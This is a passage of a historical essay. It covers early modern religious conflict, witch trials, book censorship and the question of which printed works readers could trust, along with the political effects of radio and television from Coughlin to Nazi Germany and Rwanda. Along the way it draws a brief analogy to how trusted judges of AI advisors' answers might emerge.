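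In *The Myth of Religious Violence* (2009), the theologian William Cavanaugh argues against the idea that religion is separate from politics, found in every age and culture, and peculiarly inclined to violence. He thinks this idea took hold because it helps the modern state present itself as the peacemaker that had to tame the churches. The alliances of the period are good evidence for his view. Catholic France joined the Muslim Ottoman Empire against the Catholic Charles V, an example that Convivium takes from his book. In 1635 France, with a cardinal as chief minister, entered the Thirty Years' War on the side of Protestant Sweden. Cavanaugh grants, according to the Theopolis Institute, that the churches were deeply implicated, but he argues that killing for God is not a different kind of act from killing for a nation.

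Benedict thinks Cavanaugh is wrong to deny that people of the time could separate religion from politics. French documents from around 1560 refer to "two religions" in the kingdom. In 1560, Protestant conspirators who had tried to remove the king's advisers posted a statement in Paris saying that some of them wanted church reform but would never have taken up arms for it without their political grievances. The statement is good evidence against Cavanaugh, because its writers drew the distinction he thinks they lacked. It is equally good evidence for Nexon, because they said that religion by itself had not been enough. Cavanaugh's broader argument still holds, because nothing in Nexon's mechanism depends on God, and any loyalty that joins people across regions and classes could work the same way.

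### Why disagreement was so dangerous

Neighbours can disagree about the mass without killing each other, but in sixteenth-century Europe they had unusually good reasons to fear each other. One was that rulers enforced belief. A government normally recognized one church and required everyone to attend it. Whichever side lost a struggle for control of the government could expect prison, exile or worse, so both Protestants and Catholics had reason to seize power first.

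Rulers who had turned Protestant also had church land to lose. In 1629 the emperor Ferdinand II, who was then winning the Thirty Years' War, ordered Protestants to give back all the church land they had taken since 1552. Lutheran princes who had stayed out of the war, or had even supported him, now stood to lose territory that their families had held for decades. In 1631 the most important of them allied with Sweden against him.

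Many people also believed that God punished whole communities. If a town allowed false worship, God might send plague or a failed harvest to everyone in it. A devout Catholic could therefore see a Protestant who smashed a statue of a saint as a danger to the whole town. Protestants felt the same about the mass, which they considered idolatry. In March 1562 the Duke of Guise's men set off the first of the French wars of religion by killing several dozen Protestants who were worshipping in a barn at Vassy, in Champagne. Ten years later, in the St Bartholomew's Day massacre, Catholic crowds killed some 3,000 Protestants in Paris and thousands more in other towns.

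### Witch trials

Rivalry between churches may also have harmed people who took no side in it. European courts tried at least 80,000 people for witchcraft between about 1520 and 1700 and executed about half of them. Leeson and Russ explain the trials as a form of advertising. Where nearly everyone was loyal to the Catholic Church, as in Spain and Italy, it could suppress its rivals. In divided regions it could not, so each church used witch trials to try to prove it was better at protecting people from the devil. In 1628 Protestants at Wertheim, in southern Germany, asked their count to try more witches because Catholic Bamberg and Würzburg were doing so.

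To test this, Leeson and Russ gathered records of 43,240 people tried for witchcraft in 21 countries and used battles between churches to measure how hard the churches were competing. Each extra battle in a country was associated with about 8% more people tried there in the same decade, or about 3% more after allowing for lasting differences between countries. If competition drove the trials, later battles should not predict earlier trials, and they did not. Cold weather, a popular rival explanation, had no clear effect.

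Battles are a crude measure of competition, though. Switzerland had only four and tried 9,796 people for witchcraft, while England had 65 and tried 1,197. Evidence from 553 central European cities is also mixed. A city was more likely to begin trying witches after a decade with many battles, but less likely if the battles were close by. The second finding is odd if preachers were competing for local worshippers.

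Printing spread a manual for persecuting witches. In 1487 a Dominican friar, Heinrich Kramer, published the *Malleus maleficarum* ("Hammer of Witches"). He claimed that witches belonged to a satanic conspiracy, and told judges how to question and convict them. Theologians had worked out much of the theory before printing, but it had stayed within small circles of clergy. By 1650 printers had issued 28 editions in nine cities. In the same 553 cities, the odds of a first witch trial were about 30% higher when printers had issued about three editions in the previous ten years than when they had issued one.

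The link between editions of the book and witch trials is modest, and living near a city that printed it made no difference. The book could still have had an effect, since copies travelled, but editions and trials may simply have become more common in the same decades. Trials in neighbouring towns had a stronger influence, probably because magistrates copied what they saw others do. Catholic and Protestant judges both accepted the theory. Because the rival churches agreed about witchcraft, competition gave neither a reason to check whether the belief was true.

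### Peace without agreement

No council or army ever settled who was right about the mass, but the treaties that limited the fighting gave arbiters questions they could answer without ruling on doctrine.

Under the Peace of Augsburg, the prince's faith alone decided that of his subjects. Macmillan's *Religious Violence*, a textbook account, credits the treaty with ending religious war in Germany for many decades. But it had serious gaps. It covered Catholics and Lutherans but not Calvinists, whose numbers were growing. It also required a Catholic bishop who became Lutheran to give up the lands he governed, a clause that Lutherans never accepted. And because each new prince could change his territory's faith, neighbours had a strong reason to interfere.

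In the Warsaw Confederation of 1573, the nobles of Poland and Lithuania made a religious peace that did not depend on a prince's choice. Their king had died without an heir, and as they prepared to elect a new one, they feared a civil war like the one in France. The leading candidate was a brother of the French king, and the St Bartholomew's Day massacre had happened only months earlier. The nobles promised, for themselves and their descendants, not to shed blood over differences of faith, and required future kings to swear to keep the peace. They enforced the promise themselves, since a king who broke it would face opposition from all of them.

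Leeson and Russ found three battles between Catholics and Protestants in Poland, compared with 104 in Germany. Their count leaves out the Cossack uprising of 1648, in which Orthodox Christians fought a largely Catholic nobility. The promise protected nobles far better than peasants. In 1658 the Polish parliament expelled the Polish Brethren, a small church that denied the Trinity.

France reached peace by trial and error. According to Benedict, every civil war ended with an edict that preserved both faiths' right to exist, and the Edict of Nantes in 1598 was the one that lasted. Henry IV, a former Protestant who had become Catholic to secure the throne, let Protestants hold their beliefs anywhere in France and worship publicly in listed places. Special courts with judges from both faiths heard their lawsuits. Protestants also kept garrisons in many fortified towns, which gave them some protection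 if the king changed his mind. Louis XIII took the garrisons away in 1629, after further wars. In 1685 Louis XIV revoked the edict, and around 200,000 Protestants fled abroad.

The Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, corrected the weakness in the Peace of Augsburg. Each territory in the empire kept the faith it had held on 1 January 1624, even if its ruler later converted. Religious minorities that had held public services on that date could continue them, and others could at least worship at home. A court could check who had used a village church in 1624 by asking old people and reading parish accounts. In 1697 the ruler of Saxony became a Catholic so that he could be elected king of Poland, but his Saxon subjects stayed Lutheran.

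Westphalia also changed how the imperial assembly handled religious disputes. Catholics held a majority there, so Protestants feared losing every vote. Under the treaty, the two sides met separately on these disputes and had to negotiate until both agreed.

Some places had many churches and little or no war between them. In Transylvania, now part of Romania, an assembly in 1568 let congregations choose their own preachers, and four churches came to have legal standing. The Dutch Republic privileged the Calvinist church but seldom forced anyone to join it. A quarrel among Calvinists brought the country close to civil war in 1618, and the next year the winning side executed the republic's leading statesman. Still, Catholics and Mennonites, the heirs of the Anabaptists, lived there in large numbers and worshipped in churches hidden behind ordinary house fronts. Local officials often took regular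 payments to leave Catholics alone. Amsterdam's printers sold books to every group and exported works that other governments had banned.

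## Who decided what to trust once anyone could print?

The peace treaties settled who could worship where, but readers in 1600 still had to decide which pamphlets, maps and medical recipes to believe. Popes and kings tried to decide for them by controlling what printers sold, and churches tried to do so by teaching everyone the same answers. Scholars and booksellers, who had no power to punish, took much longer to find ways of showing that a book deserved trust.

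### Lists of banned books

The Catholic Church first tried to check books before they were printed. A council made this a general rule in 1515, according to Ulm (2026), *Gutenberg, or How the Curriculum Broke (and Reassembled Itself)*. The rule hardly affected Luther, whose printers mostly worked under princes and city councils that ignored it. Catholic authorities then began listing books that people were forbidden to print, sell or read. The University of Paris issued the first formal list in 1544, according to Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert (2021), *Freedom of the Press?*. Authorities in Louvain, Portugal, Venice and Spain issued their own within seven years.

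Rome did not issue its first Index of Prohibited Books until 1559. It condemned about 1,000 writings. More than half contained nothing against religion but were by authors who had left the Catholic faith. Printers and scholars objected, and in 1564 a commission replaced it with a list that also gave general rules for judging books. In principle the Roman list bound every Catholic, but rulers decided whether to enforce it. Portugal and Bavaria adopted it, France and most of Germany did not, and Spain kept its own.

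Comino, Galasso and Graziano explain in *Censorship, industry structure, and creativity* that Venice left its printers almost alone until 1547, when a shift in the European balance of power brought it closer to the pope. Venetian officials then searched the customs house, shops and storehouses, fined booksellers and burned their stock. Printers who cooperated could do well. Christophe Plantin of Antwerp, for example, published more than forty editions of an approved prayer book, according to the University of Oregon's *Catholic Reformation*.

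The censors soon fell behind. By the end of the century they were copying titles straight from the catalogue of the Frankfurt book fair, according to a review in The New York Review of Books. Protestants reprinted the lists to discredit them. The University of Notre Dame describes a 1601 version, published in Saumur, France, that includes an essay on harmless passages the inquisitors had forbidden.

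To find out if the lists worked, Becker, Pino and Vidal-Robert matched 2,118 banned authors with a catalogue of some 710,000 editions printed up to 1650. They measured how often printers in cities within 500 kilometres of the place that issued a list published each author before and after. They then compared the change for banned authors with the change for everyone else. Neither an author's lasting popularity nor a general slump in the book trade can explain a difference measured this way.

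Before the Paris list, a banned author had about a 2.3% chance of being printed in a given city in a given decade. Afterwards that chance fell by 1.5 percentage points relative to other authors, or about two thirds. The drop was 2.1 points inside France and 1.3 points outside. The Munich list of 1582 cut the chance by 1.2 points in Bavaria and had almost no effect elsewhere. Spain's list had little measurable effect, probably because the Inquisition had frightened printers long before. From 1559 on, new lists no longer reduced the printing of Protestant authors, though the Roman list and one from Parma did reduce the printing of other banned writers.

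These figures probably exaggerate how far the lists cut reading. Nervous printers could leave the author's name off the title page, which will have kept some books out of the count, and readers could buy from abroad. Still, the effect near the censor looks real, and it helped to split the book market in two. In Protestant cities of the empire, authors the church banned at some point accounted for around 60% of editions at the peak. In Catholic cities, their share fell sharply after about 1550.

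The lists also had drawbacks. Printers who had published banned authors became somewhat more likely to stop printing altogether. Becker and colleagues add in a summary of the research, *The unintended consequences of censorship*, that cities that defied the lists attracted more famous people. That finding is weaker, because it relies on where 3,670 notable Germans were born and died, and a lively town might have attracted both thinkers and daring printers for some other reason.

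### Licensing in England

Mary I, a Catholic queen who wanted to stop Protestant books, chartered the Stationers' Company in 1557. The guild helped the English crown control printing. Mary's Protestant half-sister Elizabeth kept the arrangement to stop Catholic books. A member who entered a title in the guild's register gained the sole right to print it.

Similar rules spread across Europe with less conflict between printers and censors than one might expect. According to Johns's *The Nature of the Book*, printers supported regulation for the first 250 years because it kept their trade stable. England was the first country to give up licensing, in 1695, and booksellers immediately protested that anyone could copy their books. Parliament eventually passed a copyright act, which took effect in 1710 and protected new books for fourteen years. Judges in copyright cases had to decide who owned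 a text, not whether it was true, much as German courts after 1648 could rule on a village church without ruling on the mass. The government could still prosecute libel and blasphemy, but only after publication.

### Catechisms and oaths

Catechisms taught ordinary people what to believe, but the churches also had to settle quarrels among their own theologians, who kept contradicting one another in print. After Luther died in 1546, his followers argued for thirty years about free will and what happens to the bread at communion. In 1577 theologians wrote a settlement, the Formula of Concord, and in 1580 Lutheran princes published it in one volume with the older creeds. About 8,000 pastors and teachers signed, and a ruler could dismiss those who refused. England also required signatures. From 1581 every student entering Oxford had to sign the Thirty-Nine Articles of the Church of England.

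The signatures quietened arguments inside each church but made agreement between churches harder, because a pastor who offered his Calvinist neighbours a compromise was now breaking a written promise. They did not unite all Lutherans either, since the Lutheran king of Denmark banned the new book.

### Rabbis without a state

Jewish communities set up approvals quickly, though they had no government of their own to back them. Salonika, an Ottoman city with a large Jewish population, had had a press for about thirty years when its rabbis, in 1529, forbade Jews to print anything without the permission of six rabbis. An essay in the journal Sapir reports that they threatened to ban anyone who disobeyed. In 1554 a meeting of rabbis at Ferrara, in Italy, set a similar rule for new books. Approval was usually a letter printed at the front of the book, which often forbade rivals to reprint it for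 some years.

A rabbinic ban worked because it also reached the buyers. Many Hebrew books came from Christian printers, whom rabbis could not punish. In 1550 a Venetian nobleman, Marco Antonio Giustiniani, undercut another printer's edition of a law code by Maimonides, and Rabbi Moses Isserles of Kraków told Jews not to buy Giustiniani's edition. But the system had little protection against the state. By the usual account, the two printers denounced each other's books to Rome, and in 1553 the pope ordered copies of the Talmud burned.

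Rabbis could also correct a book after publication. A collection of rulings published at Venice in 1619 contained insults against a man involved in a dispute in Mantua. His children appealed, and rabbinic authorities ordered a new version of the page and told owners to replace the old one with it. Approvals were less useful against books that were merely poor. A 1587 ruling at Ferrara included the complaint that mediocre books were pushing the worthwhile ones aside.

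### Did print itself make books reliable?

Elizabeth Eisenstein, who held that print exposed contradictions between authorities, also thought it supplied much of the reliability that these censors and rabbis were trying to impose. *Some Conjectures about the Impact of Printing on Western Society and Thought* (Eisenstein, 1968) calls this property "typographical fixity". Scribes added errors every time they copied a manuscript, and the copies wore out, burned or went missing. A printer could issue hundreds of matching copies, and the next editor could start from that text and improve it. One of her examples is Lucretius's poem on the nature of things. An Italian scholar found a manuscript of the poem in 1417 and copied it. That manuscript has since disappeared, and the poem's future stayed uncertain until a printer issued it in 1473. Thirty more editions followed before 1600.

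Eisenstein applied the same argument to astronomy. Other historians pointed out that Copernicus's 1543 book, which put the sun at the centre, had no second edition until 1566, so print did not seem to have helped the idea spread faster. She answered that Erasmus Reinhold published tables based on the book in 1551, and that astronomers used them widely.

Adrian Johns, who studied the English book trade of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, replied that people had to create this reliability. Printers expected to interpret an author's copy rather than follow it letter by letter, so authors who cared about accuracy had to supervise the printing in person. In 1631 the king's Bible printer omitted the word "not" from the commandment against adultery. By about 1525 unauthorized printers were producing Luther's German Bible at ninety times the rate of authorized ones. Johns concluded that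 piracy made any book hard to trust. *Analytical Intellectual Biography of Elizabeth L. Eisenstein* (Williams, 2004) quotes him as writing that "it is not printing per se that possesses preservative power", but printing used in particular ways.

Printing could also preserve a mistake. Shmuel Eidels, a Talmud scholar who died in 1631, described readers who misunderstood a passage and "corrected" it in the margin. A printer then mistook the correction for the true text, and every later copy repeated it.

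Eisenstein's best evidence is about how texts survived over centuries, since no single fire could destroy every copy of a book held in twenty cities. Johns's best evidence is about customers in bookshops, who could not tell a careful edition from a careless one. They can both be right, and they disagree less than their reputations suggest. In an exchange with Eisenstein in 2002, Johns agreed that the beginning of print was one of the most important episodes in Western history, and said he meant his book to supplement hers.

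Eisenstein's and Johns's evidence is biased in different ways. Eisenstein wrote mostly about scholars and famous works, which attract careful editors. Johns relied heavily on disputes, which leave more records than books that came out as planned. *Early Modern Herbals and the Book Trade* (2022) also criticizes him for treating plagiarism and piracy as one offence. Stallybrass reports that most scholars in the field think Johns has finally discredited Eisenstein's thesis, but argues that the case for a printing revolution is even stronger than she claimed. On the narrower question of whom to trust, Johns has the stronger case. A text stayed fixed when someone with a reason to care checked it, and printing alone did not ensure that anyone would.

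### Reputations, reference books and learned societies

Printers were the first to try to show readers which books to trust. Aldus Manutius of Venice marked his books with a dolphin and an anchor, and printers in Lyon copied his popular pocket editions of Latin authors. In 1503 he published a list of the copies' misprints so that buyers could recognize them. The Lyon printers used the list to correct their next editions. Luther put his own mark on authorized books in 1524, but the piracy continued.

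Scholars tried to sort existing books. In 1545 Conrad Gesner, a Swiss physician, published a 1,300-page catalogue of about 12,000 works in Latin, Greek and Hebrew. He listed bad books along with good ones and left others to judge them. Later compilers were less neutral. Pierre Bayle's dictionary of 1697 grew out of a plan to list the errors in other reference books, and in its long notes he weighs one source against another. The historian Ann Blair's *Too Much to Know* (2010) shows that medieval scholars already used indexes and collections of extracts, so print mostly expanded existing tools.

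Learned societies went further, because a group could put its name behind a claim. The Royal Society of London, founded in 1660, had a royal charter that let it license its own books. When Isaac Newton's *Principia* came out in 1687, the title page carried the approval of the society's president, Samuel Pepys. The printer, Joseph Streater, was less reputable. Johns notes that the authorities arrested him the next year in a campaign against obscene books.

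The Royal Society's secretary, Henry Oldenburg, started the *Philosophical Transactions*, now the world's longest-running scientific journal, in 1665. It had nothing like modern refereeing at first, and Oldenburg controlled it so tightly that people sometimes called him its "author" (Baldwin 2024). Editors kept that power for almost a hundred years, according to the Royal Society's *Transparency and equity have become central values in modern academic publishing* (2023). In 1752, after a satirist mocked the journal's sillier papers, the society took it over and had a committee vote on what to print.

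Referees began writing reports eighty years later. The historian Alex Csiszar describes in a 2016 *Nature* article how William Whewell, a Cambridge scholar, proposed in 1831 that the society publish reports on the papers it received. Whewell and the astronomer John Lubbock reviewed a paper about the motions of the Earth and Venus. Whewell wanted to explain why the discovery mattered, Lubbock wanted to point out mistakes in the mathematics, and they argued for months until Lubbock gave way. The society soon began keeping such reports private.

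Moxham and Fyfe (2018) explain in *The Royal Society and the prehistory of peer review, 1665-1965* that learned societies used referees to share responsibility for decisions, protect their money and guard the prestige of publication, more than to establish truth. The Royal Society repeatedly denied that a paper in its journals was certain to be right. Moxham and Fyfe add in a companion essay that authors still treated publication as a badge of honour. The phrase "peer review" dates only from the early 1970s, and *Nature* did not send every paper to outside referees until 1973.

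### How long it took

The table counts from Gutenberg's press, in about 1450. Counting from Luther's protest takes 67 years off each figure.

| Arbiter | Date | Years after the press | What it judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aldus's warning against copies | 1503 | about 50 | Whether an edition was genuine |
| Rabbinic approval in Salonika | 1529 | about 80 | Whether Jews could print a text |
| Paris list of banned books | 1544 | about 95 | Whether a book was heretical |
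| Stationers' Company charter | 1557 | about 105 | Who could print |
| *Philosophical Transactions* | 1665 | about 215 | What an editor found worth reporting |
| Copyright in England | 1710 | about 260 | Who owned a text |
| Written referee reports | 1832 | about 380 | Whether a paper was sound enough to publish |
| Refereeing as a norm across science | 1970s | over 500 | The same, for most journals |

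Voluntary arbiters that judged the quality of a claim therefore took between two and four centuries to appear, and longer to become normal. Some of that delay had causes other than the press, because a scientific journal also needed a reliable postal service and enough people doing experiments to fill its pages.

The lag matters for any forecast because AI advisors are spreading much faster than books did. Printers needed fifty years to reach most of Europe's largest cities, while chatbots reached about half of American adults within four years of ChatGPT's release. If trusted judges of AI answers took even a tenth as long to appear as written referee reports did, they would take nearly forty years, and a generation would grow up without them.

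The delay could be much shorter with AI advisors, because courts, scientific journals and newspapers already exist. Salonika's rabbis needed only thirty years from the city's first press because people already obeyed them. English copyright came fifteen years after licensing ended because courts already existed to enforce it.

However, the arbiters of print judged texts that did not change. A referee who approved an article in 1850 approved the same words that people read in 1900. A company can change how its AI advisor answers from one week to the next, so a review may be out of date before anyone has learned to trust the reviewer. Volume was also a problem for the Catholic Church's Index of Forbidden Books. Catholic World Report's *When the Church condemned books* explains that the Church gave up the Index partly because the number of new publications in the twentieth century made a fixed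 catalogue impractical. The last addition came in 1961, and the Index ended in 1966.

Acting quickly has its own risks. Those who moved fastest to judge printed works often had the power to punish, and some used it badly. Rome had to replace its first list of banned books after five years, and the Stationers used their privileges to keep out competitors. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that laws passed in alarm at a new technology, from the press to ChatGPT, tend to protect established firms. He prefers that courts apply old, general rules against fraud and harm. That approach suits injuries that courts already recognize, but it does less to help a reader choose between two honest accounts, such as those of rival astronomers, which English courts did not settle.

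## What did radio and television do to political authority?

Governments spent most of the sixteenth century trying to control printers, but they took charge of radio within a few years because two stations on the same wavelength interfere with each other and somebody has to decide which one stops.

Early enthusiasts expected radio to bring people together. Indicator's *We have always worried about new forms of communication* quotes the wireless pioneer Guglielmo Marconi, who predicted in 1912 that it "will make war impossible, because it will make war ridiculous". The Titanic sank that same year, and amateur operators spread false reports during the rescue. Congress then passed a law requiring anyone with a transmitter to hold a licence.

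### How American radio filled up

Regular broadcasting in the United States is usually dated to November 1920, when the Pittsburgh station KDKA read out the results of the presidential election. Stations were cheap to start, and by the end of 1922 more than 500 were on the air. Their owners included radio manufacturers, department stores, newspapers, universities and churches.

Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, gave each station a wavelength and hours of operation. But Congress had written the 1912 law with ships in mind, and it barely covered what he could do to a station that disobeyed. Zenith, a Chicago radio maker whose station had permission for only two hours a week, moved to a wavelength set aside for Canada. The government took the company to court, and in April 1926 a federal judge ruled that Hoover had no power to stop it.

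Hoover stopped trying to regulate broadcasting that summer. About 200 new stations opened over the following months, and existing ones changed wavelength or raised their power. In many cities listeners heard whistling, or two programmes at once. Too many stations could make one another impossible to hear, which had never been a problem in printing, because an extra pamphlet did not make the others illegible.

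The Radio Act of February 1927 cancelled every existing licence. It set up a Federal Radio Commission, which could license a station only if that served the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". In 1928 the commission moved most stations to new frequencies, reserved forty channels for powerful stations that could reach distant listeners at night, and made many small stations share a channel or close at sunset. About half of the university stations shut within a few years. The commission said in 1929 that "there is not room in the broadcast band for every school of thought" to have its own station, and that it would favour stations that offered something to everybody.

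Economics also favoured concentration. The National Broadcasting Company (NBC) started in 1926 and the Columbia Broadcasting System (CBS) in 1927. Both sent programmes by telephone line to stations across the country, so hundreds of towns shared the cost of one orchestra or comedian. By the end of 1938, 341 of the 660 commercial stations belonged to a national network, and together they had more than 97% of the country's night-time broadcasting power.

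After watching the confusion among America's many radio stations, British officials steered the radio manufacturers into a single British Broadcasting Company in 1922. It became a public corporation in 1927, and every household with a set paid a yearly fee to fund it. Nobody else could legally broadcast television in Britain until 1955, or radio until 1973.

The BBC was careful, but it was not a government mouthpiece. During the General Strike of 1926 it read out statements from the unions as well as from ministers. However, its head, John Reith, kept the leader of the Labour Party off the air and held back an appeal for compromise by the Archbishop of Canterbury, because he feared that the government would otherwise take over the company.

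Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) quotes the journalist John Burn-Murdoch, who thinks high barriers to entry in radio and television created "a monopoly for the voices and views of elites and experts". That describes the 1930s well but not the early 1920s, when a church could broadcast its sermons. Much of the barrier came from licensing rather than from the equipment.

### A doctor and two preachers

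The commission soon had to decide what the public interest ruled out. John Brinkley, a doctor in Milford, Kansas, had grown rich by transplanting goat glands into men who wanted their virility back. On his station, KFKB, he read letters from sick listeners he had never examined and told them which of his numbered medicines to buy. The druggists who sold the medicines paid him a share of the proceeds. The commission refused to renew his licence in 1930, and an appeals court upheld the decision. That autumn he ran for governor of Kansas as a write-in candidate and won close to 30% of the vote. He then built a far more powerful station just across the Mexican border and broadcast to Americans from there, with interruptions, until 1941.

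Robert Shuler, a Methodist pastor in Los Angeles, was a harder case. He used his church's station to attack Catholics, Jews and local officials. Some of the officials deserved it, and one district attorney he had denounced went to prison for taking bribes. The commission took away the station's licence in 1931. The appeals court held that this was not censorship, because Shuler could still say whatever he liked off the air.

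Any medical board could have told the commission that Brinkley was a danger. But to judge Shuler, the commission had to decide which accusations against public men were fair, and his listeners and targets would never have agreed on that.

The commission had no authority over speakers who owned no station. Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest near Detroit, began with children's programmes in the 1920s and turned to politics when the Depression came. He put together his own network of stations and bought time on them. *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion* (Wang, 2021) puts his weekly audience at 30 million. Coughlin supported Franklin Roosevelt in 1932 but was denouncing him by the 1936 election.

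Wang calculated the strength of Coughlin's signal in each county from the location and power of the stations that carried him, then compared otherwise similar counties where hills or distance made reception better or worse. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher, Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote was about 4% lower than average, according to an interview with Wang in the American Economic Association's *Demagoguery on the airwaves* (2021). An abstract in ScienceNews' *Tianyi Wang* puts the same effect at about two percentage points.

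Wang estimates that Coughlin persuaded about 28% of his listeners to vote against Roosevelt. Most studies of news media find rates between 6% and 20%, and one estimated about 11% for Fox News. But a figure like this depends on an estimate of how many people listened in each place, because signal strength only shows who could have listened. Roosevelt still won 61% of the vote in 1936, and the candidate Coughlin backed got less than 2%.

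Coughlin's effect was larger among Catholics and smaller in counties where more people could read. In the late 1930s he turned openly anti-Semitic, and cities with better reception then became more likely to have a branch of the German-American Bund, a pro-Nazi organization. Reception made no such difference before his turn, which suggests that the broadcasts were responsible. Surveys showed traces of his views among listeners after he went off the air.

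The radio industry and the Church silenced Father Coughlin. In 1939 the National Association of Broadcasters decided to stop carrying him, and in 1942 his church ordered him to give up politics. PBS's *The Father Coughlin Story* (2022) reports that he told an interviewer long afterwards that the people would have supported him if he had resisted, but that he gave in because "my church had spoken".

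### German radio before and after Hitler took power

Germany is the cleanest test of what control of radio could do, because control changed hands while the transmitters stayed in place. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) divides the period into three parts.

| Period | What listeners heard | Estimated effect of radio |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1929 | Concerts, plays, lectures and almost no politics | None on political outcomes |
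| 1929 to January 1933 | Ministers and parties defending the republic, with the Nazis almost entirely shut out | Nazi vote 4.1 percentage points lower in September 1930 |
| From 30 January 1933 | Hitler and his ministers, with most opponents shut out | Nazi vote 2.9 points higher in March 1933 |

The government changed course in 1929 because nationalist parties, the Nazis among them, had forced a referendum against Germany's war reparations. Nazi speakers got on the air only four times between 1923 and late January 1933. In the five weeks before the election of March 1933, they made 28 broadcasts, 16 of them by Hitler.

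Adena and colleagues calculated the strength of the radio signal in 958 districts at each of the five parliamentary elections from 1928 to 1933, and tested whether the Nazi vote grew faster or slower where reception was better. Reception was best in cities, whose voters differed from farmers in many ways, but those lasting differences cannot explain why radio's effect reversed within a few months. Radio also had no effect on votes before 1929, when it did not yet carry politics, which supports their findings.

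The national totals are less certain, because they extrapolate from small differences in reception between districts to a Germany with no radio at all. The March 1933 figure has a further problem, because police were arresting Communist leaders and Nazi gangs were attacking Social Democrats during the campaign. If the violence was worst in the towns with good reception, it may account for part of the 2.9 points.

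Radio neither brought Hitler to power nor prevented his rise. The Nazi vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to more than 18% in 1930, during an economic collapse, while radio was hurting the party. Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, boasted in August 1933 that the Nazis could not have taken power without radio. The historian Clemens Zimmermann thinks such boasts misled later scholars into overrating propaganda, and the election figures mostly support his view as far as voting is concerned.

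Radio mattered more once the dictatorship was in place. Where the signal was strong, more people joined the party, more wrote anti-Semitic letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*, and the authorities deported more Jews, mostly after denunciations by neighbours. The broadcasts worked best in towns that had attacked their Jewish residents during the Black Death of 1348–50, or that had voted heavily for extreme nationalists in 1924. But in towns with a sizable Jewish community and little history of anti-Semitism, better reception was associated with fewer letters and deportations.

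A broadcast can change listeners' minds, or it can simply signal to people who already hate their neighbours that nobody will punish them for acting on that hatred. The second effect cannot explain the backfire, because knowing they would go unpunished would not make people in a tolerant town more tolerant, so some listeners must have recoiled from the message itself.

The republic had also made the takeover easier. In the second half of 1932 it brought the regional broadcasting companies under the Interior Ministry, and the minister ordered a daily "Government Hour" on every station. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and inherited this system.

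### Three newscasts at dinner time

NBC, CBS and the American Broadcasting Company (ABC) dominated television in the United States for decades, much as networks had dominated radio. Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, calls their news perhaps the best example of a converging medium, one that narrows the range of accounts a population receives. He quotes the historian Charles Ponce de Leon, who reports that in the mid-1960s 90% of televisions in use at the dinner hour showed one of the three network newscasts. By the mid-1970s the figure was 75%.

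With three channels, each did best by appealing to nearly everyone, so they sounded alike. Their reporters relied heavily on politicians, diplomats and spokesmen for large organizations. Viewers could easily conclude that everyone important held views within a narrow range.

That consensus left a lot out. In 1961 CBS dismissed correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, activists whom white mobs attacked for riding buses across the segregated South. Matthews notes that networks accepted the same opinions a few years later, because the country's mood had changed. The newscasts followed public opinion on segregation more than they led it. A presidential commission on the urban riots of 1967 found that black people held fewer than 5% of editorial jobs in the news business, and it blamed the press for seeing the country from a white perspective.

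Local stations could further limit what viewers saw. WLBT in Jackson, Mississippi, cut off network programmes about civil rights, sometimes with a notice blaming technical trouble. The United Church of Christ challenged the station's licence, and in 1969 a federal court ordered the government to take it away.

Matthews' figures are good evidence that Americans saw similar news, but they do not show that the news made them agree. Agreement could also have come from the mix of liberals and conservatives in both parties and from the Cold War, which gave them a common enemy. Shared newscasts did not prevent riots in dozens of cities, several political assassinations and a bitter fight over the Vietnam War in the same decade. The 90% figure also counts only the sets that were switched on, and many of their owners had nothing else to watch at that hour.

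### The Fairness Doctrine

Regulators also pushed stations toward the middle. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which replaced the radio commission in 1934, ruled in 1941 that stations must not take sides. In 1949 it let them do so under what became known as the Fairness Doctrine. Stations had to give reasonable time to controversial public questions and let people with opposing views be heard, but the FCC did not have to decide who was right.

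Under the fairness doctrine, the Federal Communications Commission had to decide what counted as controversial and which views deserved a reply. In 1964 a small station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, broadcast a right-wing preacher's attack on the journalist Fred Cook, and Cook demanded free time to answer. The Supreme Court sided with him in 1969, reasoning that there were fewer frequencies than people who wanted them. The broadcaster Fred Friendly later reported that Democratic officials had encouraged such complaints to make right-wing radio too expensive to run. Stations could also avoid demands for reply time by not airing controversial subjects.

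By the 1980s the United States had about 10,000 radio stations, and it was harder to argue that they were scarce. The FCC abolished the Fairness Doctrine in August 1987, after President Reagan vetoed a bill that would have written it into law. Rush Limbaugh, a conservative host, began his national programme a year later, and by the mid-1990s more than 600 stations carried it.

The end of the fairness doctrine probably sped up the rise of political talk radio, as the timing suggests, but the change was already coming for other reasons. Music was moving to FM, which sounded better, and AM stations needed something cheap to fill the day. Satellites had also made it easy to send one programme to hundreds of stations. The doctrine had never applied to cable channels, so Fox News, which started in 1996, would have been free to take sides anyway.

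### Rwanda's hate radio

In 1994 a radio station incited genocide in Rwanda. Extremists from the Hutu majority seized the government in April, after the president's plane was shot down, and organized the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority in about a hundred days. The station, Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), called Tutsis cockroaches, urged listeners to kill them and sometimes said where to find them. Rwanda had between 30 and 60 independent newspapers with views from across the political spectrum, but few people in rural areas could read them.

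In *Propaganda and Conflict*, Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) used Rwanda's hills to measure the broadcasts' effect. Two neighbouring villages could be equally far from a transmitter while a hilltop blocked the signal to one of them, and which village lost the signal had little to do with how much people there hated Tutsis. He mapped reception in 1,065 villages and counted how many people local courts later prosecuted in each.

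Where reception was one standard deviation better, 12 to 13% more people took part in the killing. The study attributes about 51,000 perpetrators nationwide, or 10% of the total, to the station. Radio Rwanda, the older and less extreme state station, had no such effect, so good reception alone was not enough to increase participation.

Much of the effect of the Rwandan radio station RTLM spread from village to village. Its broadcasts led an estimated 6,000 people to join militias in places that could hear them, and another 16,000 through spillover from neighbouring places. Yanagizawa-Drott thinks the broadcasts won over a few local leaders, who then recruited people in person. The Reformation had spread in a similar way, through preachers who read Luther and passed his ideas on to parishioners who had not read him.

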